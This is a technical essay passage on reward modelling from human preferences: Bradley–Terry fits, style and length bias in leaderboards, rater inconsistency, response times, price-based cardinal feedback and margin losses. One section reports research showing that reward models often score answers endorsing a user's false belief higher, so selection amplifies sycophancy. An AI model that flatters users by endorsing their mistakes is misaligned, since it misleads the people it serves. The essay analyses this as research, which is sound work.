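A leaning doesn't have to break the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose attention is the same on every pair, and each response has some appeal t that has nothing to do with its quality Q, perhaps because it is long or neatly formatted. The leaning towards A is then t_A − t_B, and the log-odds are

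(aQ_A + t_A) − (aQ_B + t_B).

This is a difference between two scores, so the model fits exactly if each response's score is aQ + t. Its predictions can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose attention a is 1, and a longer answer is 1 lower in quality Q than a short one but 1.5 higher in appeal t. The longer answer scores 0.5 higher, and raters prefer it 62% of the time. No check that uses only the comparisons can show that it scored higher because of its length.

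Chatbot Arena's operators have tried to remove the effect of such tastes from their ratings. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit for the relative difference between two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages (LMSYS, *Does style matter?*, 2024). Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249 on a normalised scale, followed by lists at 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

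This is good evidence that style and votes are correlated, but weaker evidence about how much of a rating is undeserved. LMSYS notes that length may be correlated with quality. For example, working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and the adjustment then removes some of the quality along with the style. Someone also has to decide what counts as style, because the votes don't determine it. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) adds emojis and emotional tone to Arena's list. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, also adjusts for loading time, which isn't a property of the answer.

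Agreement with the user can affect the score in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. They take the log-odds that raters prefer an answer endorsing the belief to one correcting it, and average these over all such pairs. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average has the same sign as the mean score of the endorsing answers minus that of the correcting answers. A positive average therefore means that the reward model scores agreement higher on average.

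An answer can win most of its comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose an endorsing answer beats each of nine correcting answers 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, outstanding one only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of its comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, had a language model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt, and scored all the answers with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher mean score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made endorsement more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

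The scores don't show why agreement did well. Raters may like answers that support the user, or they may share the user's misconception. The reward model may also fail to distinguish true answers from false ones. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters tend to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness. That supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

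### Answers without a settled view

The raters discussed so far all had some reason to prefer one response. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no opinion about what they are asked to judge. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

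The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated an identical response twice and gave ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as opinions formed on the spot. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent and classified them largely by content, these percentages don't describe ratings in general.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When a person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Raters with above-average consistency also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. They may be right, but someone who rates nearly everything close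 to 100 will also look consistent, so part of the pattern could come from the scale.

These data are ratings of single items, not comparisons, but a rater who has no opinion when comparing two responses still has to pick one. Choosing at random narrows the gap between the scores, as randomly flipped labels do, while choosing the longer response adds to the leaning toward longer responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that opinions formed on the spot can still be informative, because a person who picks A in 75% of contexts does have a weak preference for it. They also warn that repeating a question won't expose raters who consistently apply different standards, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive.

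### When a score tracks quality

A Bradley–Terry score tracks quality if raters notice the relevant differences, judge them by the intended standard, and are about equally sensitive on every pair. Then b is zero and a is constant, so every score gap is the same multiple of the difference in quality. These conditions are plausible for clear-cut tasks, such as choosing between a right and a wrong answer to a simple sum, but much less plausible for long technical answers, where raters may miss the main error.

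Uneven sensitivity can distort the ranking as well as the sizes of the gaps. In the previous section's example, raters preferred A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. These preferences could come from true qualities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with attention of 0.41 for A against B, 0.20 for A against C and 1.99 for B against C. The majority would then have preferred the better option in every pair, but the fit, which put B first, would still be wrong.

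Developers could test some of this by imitating the bar experiment. They could plant errors of known severity in otherwise identical responses and record how often raters choose the version without the error. This would show which errors raters notice, but someone would first have to decide how severe each error is.

### What response times can add

When choices are noisy, you need some assumption about the noise to infer from choice frequencies which option a person prefers on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can replace that assumption. This relies on people choosing faster when they perceive a larger difference between the options.

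Let v be A's advantage as a person perceives it at the moment of choice, which varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks A when v is positive and B when it is negative. A choice made within a given time means that v was larger than some threshold s in one direction or the other. Suppose that, for every time limit, the person makes at least as many choices of A as of B within it. Then

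P(v > s) ≥ P(v < −s) for every s > 0.

Integrating both sides over s gives the average of the positive part of v on the left and the average size of its negative part on the right. The average of v is therefore at least zero, whatever the shape of the noise.

Response times could settle a case that comparisons alone can't. Two pools of raters described earlier both split evenly between A and B, although A was better on average in one and worse in the other. In the first pool, half the raters strongly preferred A and half slightly preferred B, so choices of A would be fast and choices of B slow. In the second pool, choices of B would be the fast ones. But comparing raters this way assumes that everyone takes the same time over a preference of the same strength. In economics, *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) already uses response times to rank the strength of preferences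 across populations in large surveys.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, bring response times into reward modelling through the drift-diffusion model, a psychological model of decisions. Evidence for A accumulates at a rate r, the difference in reward, with random noise added. The person picks A when the total reaches c and B when it reaches −c. This gives

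P(A over B) = σ(2cr) and mean time = c tanh(cr) / r.

The choice probabilities are exactly those of a Bradley–Terry model. If we count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is 2σ(2cr) − 1 = tanh(cr), and dividing it by the mean time gives r/c. From choices alone, we can estimate only the product cr. Multiplying cr by r/c gives r², so we can distinguish a cautious person with a weak preference from a hasty person with a strong one.

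Response times help most when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found. The variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues imply that estimating r for one pair from choices alone takes about 1.2 times as many comparisons as using both choices and times if one option is chosen 75% of the time, and about 11 times as many if it is chosen 99% of the time. When a preference is nearly certain, almost every choice is the same, but the times still vary with the strength of the preference. These figures assume that the diffusion model is correct and that the researchers know how much of each response time was spent on something other than deciding.

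That is difficult with text, because reading takes time too. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as one rater's choices, and uses only their order. Its loss trains the reward model to give larger gaps to quicker choices. For a choice without a usable time, it reduces to the ordinary pairwise logistic loss. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of a standard Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data.

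Xing hopes that response times will separate near-ties from large differences that raters failed to notice. The bar experiment can't confirm this, because the difference between the bars was always visible. In the diffusion model, r is the difference that affects the rater, so a rater who overlooks a security flaw would take as long as one comparing two equally good programs. There is also little evidence yet from real annotation. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated their response times, and for language models they instead used agreement between raters to indicate how strong a preference was. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including comparisons of images.

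## Asking raters how much better one response is

Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer a response instead of inferring it from response times. This is called cardinal feedback, whereas a label that only identifies the better response is ordinal feedback. Developers have mostly avoided cardinal feedback because they expected it to be noisy and tiring to provide. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need it anyway, and they collected over 25,000 such judgments by asking raters to name a price.

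Their five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, saw prompts and pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and Chatbot Arena. They chose the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one, though no money changed hands. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the rater would have paid 6.34 for the better answer. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" acceptably, and the rater would have paid 0.13. The raters reported that naming a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

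### Why comparisons cannot weigh one prompt against another

The argument for collecting prices rests on an impossibility proof that needs only two prompts. Suppose Ana and Ben are each choosing between two policies. Policy M gives the better answer to a question about a child's dose of paracetamol, and policy P writes the better birthday poem. Ana and Ben agree on both comparisons, but Ana values the better medical answer at 10 and the better poem at 1, while Ben values them at 1 and 3, so Ana is better off with M and Ben with P.

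Ana and Ben agree on every pair, so they produce identical comparison data. A training method that uses only these data must return the same policy for both, whatever the loss and however many pairs they label. That policy is wrong for Ben if it is M and wrong for Ana if it is P.

The proof assumes that no available policy gives both of the better answers. This is realistic when a network has limited capacity or has to stay close to its starting model. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs through a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average loss fell. Some of these increases may be training noise, but they suggest that training does worse on some pairs in order to do better on others. Even a policy that can improve on both prompts faces a trade-off under a KL penalty, because the score gap on each prompt determines how far the policy moves there.

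In the proof, each person always answers a given comparison the same way. If choices vary, their frequencies contain more information, and a Bradley–Terry reward model uses the log-odds as weights. Suppose raters prefer the better medical answer 80% of the time and the better poem 95% of the time. The score gaps are 1.39 and 2.94, so the total score favours policy P, even if every rater thinks the medical answer matters ten times as much. The log-odds are the right weights only if the score gap is the same multiple of importance on every prompt. The corrected typo in the previous section shows how badly this condition can fail.

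More labels would not help, because comparisons reveal a reward difference only relative to the noise in raters' choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets this noise vary from prompt to prompt. Multiplying both the rewards and the noise for medical prompts by ten leaves every preference probability unchanged, but makes those prompts count ten times as much in the total.

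### Training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum replace the pairwise logistic loss with a squared error. If w is the price a rater would pay to move from response B to response A, the loss is

(r_A − r_B − w)².

If one pair has many prices, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals their average. For the college admissions assistant, the gap would be the average gain of 3.2 from mentioning the grant, provided customers named prices that matched their utilities. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if every pair has an accurate price, a policy that maximises the fitted reward is the one the person prefers. The rewards for each prompt still include an arbitrary constant, which does no harm here, but rewards for all prompts are now in the same unit.

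Their experiments use the equivalent loss for DPO, which fits β times the change in the log-probability ratio to the price. The first experiment tests the theory most directly, by comparing two policies that differ on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to say which policy is better overall. The same rater also compared the responses to each prompt and priced the differences. Training on prices favoured the rater's preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on prices was right 92% of the time and training on comparisons 33%. Both could be right because some raters were indifferent. This is good evidence that people can put prices on improvements that match their overall judgment. However, the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so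 the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of raters. The price-trained policy received the exact difference between the two rewards, while the ordinary policy received only its sign. The price-trained policy reached a 50% higher mean reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the ordinary one did after 14,000. This result is more an upper limit on the benefit than an estimate of it, because prices from human raters would not match the target so exactly.

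In the third experiment, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the human prices. The table shows the share of held-out pairs that each trained model ranked correctly and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
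| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, training on prices lowered accuracy on style and raised it on pairs that mattered more. But most of these accuracies are close to chance, and the researchers report no error bars. The results also depend heavily on β. At β = 0.01, the price-trained model ranked 65% of all pairs correctly, while the other ranked 50%. At β = 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly.

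Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices they collected are evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the model implies a logistic distribution and the prices cluster more tightly around zero than that. This argument doesn't work, because the model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise when raters compare a given pair and doesn't restrict how the gaps are distributed across different pairs.

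### Margins, weights and ratings

Most developers who want to know the strength of a preference ask for a category, such as "slightly better" or "much better", which takes less thought than a price. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), whose raters chose among four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta added the level to the loss as a margin m:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

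A larger margin makes training push the two scores further apart. Meta reported that the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs where one response was clearly better, and moved its scores towards two extremes. Meta's later paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), dropped the margin because the improvement shrank as the data grew. Lambert writes that using preference strength in training has not become standard practice.

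With a margin, the fitted gap no longer equals the log-odds. Suppose all the labels on a pair carry the same margin, and a share p of them favours A. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (1 + e^(d − m)) / (1 + e^(−d − m)),

where d is the score gap. With m = 0, the right side is e^d, as in the ordinary fit. With m = 1, a 75% preference produces a gap of 1.78 instead of 1.10, and with m = 3 it produces 3.70. The gap now mixes agreement with strength, in proportions that depend on the numbers the developer assigns to the categories.

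It was hard to say whether such labels help, because datasets with comparisons and datasets with ratings contained different prompts and responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for the same responses. Three to five raters first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. They fine-tuned the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with one regression loss and three pairwise losses, and tested the reward models on RewardBench. They also trained with the pairwise losses starting from the finished regression model. In the table, d is the score gap in favour of the chosen response, m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the preference, and s is a single response's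 helpfulness rating.

| Method | Loss | Accuracy | Accuracy, starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating regression | (r − s)² | 93.0% | – |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log σ(d) | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | −log σ(d − m) | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | −m log σ(d) | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers' scaled loss multiplies each pair's loss by a strength m, so a pair marked "much better" (m = 3) counts as three records. If every label on a pair has the same strength, m cancels and the fitted gap between the two rewards is still the log-odds. Strength then matters only when the network can't fit all pairs at once, because it gives the strong pairs more weight. With one label per pair, the gap keeps growing during training, and tripling the gradient makes it grow faster. By the time an ordinary label has produced a gap of 2.20, a "much better"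 label has produced one of about 3.3.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as the model uses all the information in the labels. The near-tie between regression and the scaled loss supports the claim that the choice matters little. The evidence for using preference strength is weaker, because the scaled loss gained just over a point and the margin gained nothing when training started from scratch. When the researchers applied the three pairwise losses directly to a policy through DPO, the scores on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with an automatic judge, were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. Khorasani and colleagues later added a margin to DPO on HelpSteer3, a larger dataset from the same series. With a reward model as judge, the resulting policy beat ordinary DPO on 54.8% of 800 prompts at eight billion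 parameters and on 50.6% at one billion.

None of these experiments tests the claim that developers need cardinal feedback to weigh prompts against each other. RewardBench checks only whether a reward model orders two responses to the same prompt correctly. The labels were not designed to weigh prompts either. Raters were told to mark a response "much better" if it was correct and the other was not, so the label would be the same whether the error was a wrong trivia answer or a wrong dose of medicine. A perfect poem and a perfect medical answer also both get the highest helpfulness rating.

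Ratings provide the common zero that comparisons lack. The regression model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, with 0 meaning "not helpful", while those of the best Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering data with a fixed threshold. But a five-point scale misses small differences. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines the two kinds of label by adding marks of good, normal or bad to some comparisons. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, so its main benefit is a score with an absolute meaning.

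### Strength and agreement

If the strength a rater reports measured the same thing as agreement among raters, the log-odds would already contain the information in the strength labels. Khorasani and colleagues checked how the two are related in HelpSteer3. They held out one rater's judgment of a pair at a time and kept the case only if there were at least two other raters and all of them preferred the same response. They then grouped the cases by the average strength the other raters reported, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and counted how often the held-out rater agreed with them.

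| Average strength reported by the others | Held-out judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Strong judgments predicted the held-out rater's choice 3.65 percentage points more often than weak ones (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32), so strength contains some information about agreement. But the size of the difference is hard to interpret, because weak judgments already predicted the choice 96.35% of the time, which left no room for a larger difference. In log-odds, 96.35% is 3.27, while 99.81%, the lower end of the interval for the strongest group, is 6.26. A difference that looks negligible as a percentage could therefore correspond to a doubling of the score gap.

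The two rates of exactly 100% may also result from how the data were prepared. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. Under that rule, a dissenter can remain only if they chose −1 and the other two both chose 1. If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter, no disagreement could appear in the two stronger groups, even if the raters originally disagreed.

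The audit suggests that a weak stated preference can go with strong agreement, because raters often called a difference slight and still agreed almost every time about which response was better. The agreement rate would be lower without the requirement that the other raters be unanimous. A rate of 96% would give a score gap of over 3, which few people would call slight. The audit can't show whether "much better" means a difference three times as large as "slightly better". Khorasani and colleagues point out that it also can't show whether a strong label reflects a large difference in quality or one that is large relative to the noise.

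In principle, strength labels could separate the reward difference from the noise. Khorasani and colleagues consider a model that subtracts a known margin c from the reward difference before dividing by the noise q on that prompt, giving (r_A − r_B − c)/q. If the same pair appears with two different margins, subtracting one value from the other removes the rewards and leaves the difference in margins divided by q, so q can be calculated. More generally, q can be recovered only if the margins can't be written as differences between fixed numbers assigned to the responses. The margins must also be in the same units as the reward, which category labels don't provide. Leaving aside a few responses compared with themselves, the first condition held for none of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 and for 12 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3, because nearly every prompt has only one pair. Their method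 therefore estimates q with a network shared across prompts, and they do not claim that it recovers the true noise.

### Comparing one person's numbers with another's

A common objection to cardinal feedback is that people use number scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured this in PRISM's 0–100 ratings. He modelled the rating that person j gives a response as

α_j r + β_j + noise,

where r is a shared reward model's score. The offset β_j is how generously the person rates in general, and the slope α_j is how many points they add for each unit of score. Because most people supply few ratings, he moved each person's estimates towards the average for everyone, and moved them further where the data were thinner.

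Giving each of 1,394 people their own offset and slope, instead of using one of each for everybody, reduced the typical error in predicting new ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because a person's offset and positive slope never change the order of two scores. So people differ in how they use the scale, but correcting for this removed only a small part of the error. The gain also depended on the underlying model. When Raj trained on HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, the correction made predictions worse for two of three Llama models.

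Cardinal comparisons remove differences in offset between raters, but not differences in slope. If one person rates everything 20 points higher than another, that offset cancels when each compares two responses. But someone who spreads their ratings twice as widely also reports differences twice as large. Raj found that part of his improvement came from the offsets alone and appeared even when he shuffled the reward model's scores. The slopes contributed less. This supports Whitfill and Slocum's reply that prices for differences avoid some of the trouble with ratings, and that money is a scale people already know.

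Wealth creates a difference in slope, since a richer rater may pay more for every improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by their standard deviation, which removes this effect if the rater's prices are all higher by the same factor. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the preferred policy unchanged. But the theorem covers one constant for all prompts, and they divide by a different one for each rater. Only one rater priced each pair in their training data. Suppose one rater receives mostly medical questions and names prices with a standard deviation of 10, while another receives requests for poems and names prices with a standard deviation of 1. After division, a typical medical improvement counts no more than a typical improvement to a poem, even though the prices were meant to capture such differences. Having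 raters price some of the same pairs would help distinguish differences in their scales from differences in their prompts.

Stated prices may also differ from what people would really pay, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues in support of the view that real and hypothetical payments give broadly similar results. Exaggeration would do no harm if it raised all prices by the same proportion, but it would if people exaggerated more for some prompts, such as those about health. The wording of the question may matter too, since raters valued some improvements in dollars and others relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the researchers combined both kinds of label to have more data. Raters were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and someone with no sick child may not pay much for a correct dose.

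Even honest prices still don't show whose gain is larger. If one person would pay $5 for an improvement and another $1, the first may benefit more or may simply have more money, and averaging the prices requires an assumption about which is true. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this question by treating the developer's preference as the only one to satisfy and using raters to help measure it. That is consistent, but the prices then have to reflect what the developer cares about, and what five raters would personally pay may not. A developer who takes this view could instead decide directly how much a medical error should count against a clumsy poem. A developer who wants to serve many users has to decide how much each user's dollar counts. Using raw prices gives more influence to people who can pay more, while dividing by each person's standard deviation gives everyone about the same influence,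 including people who have little at stake.
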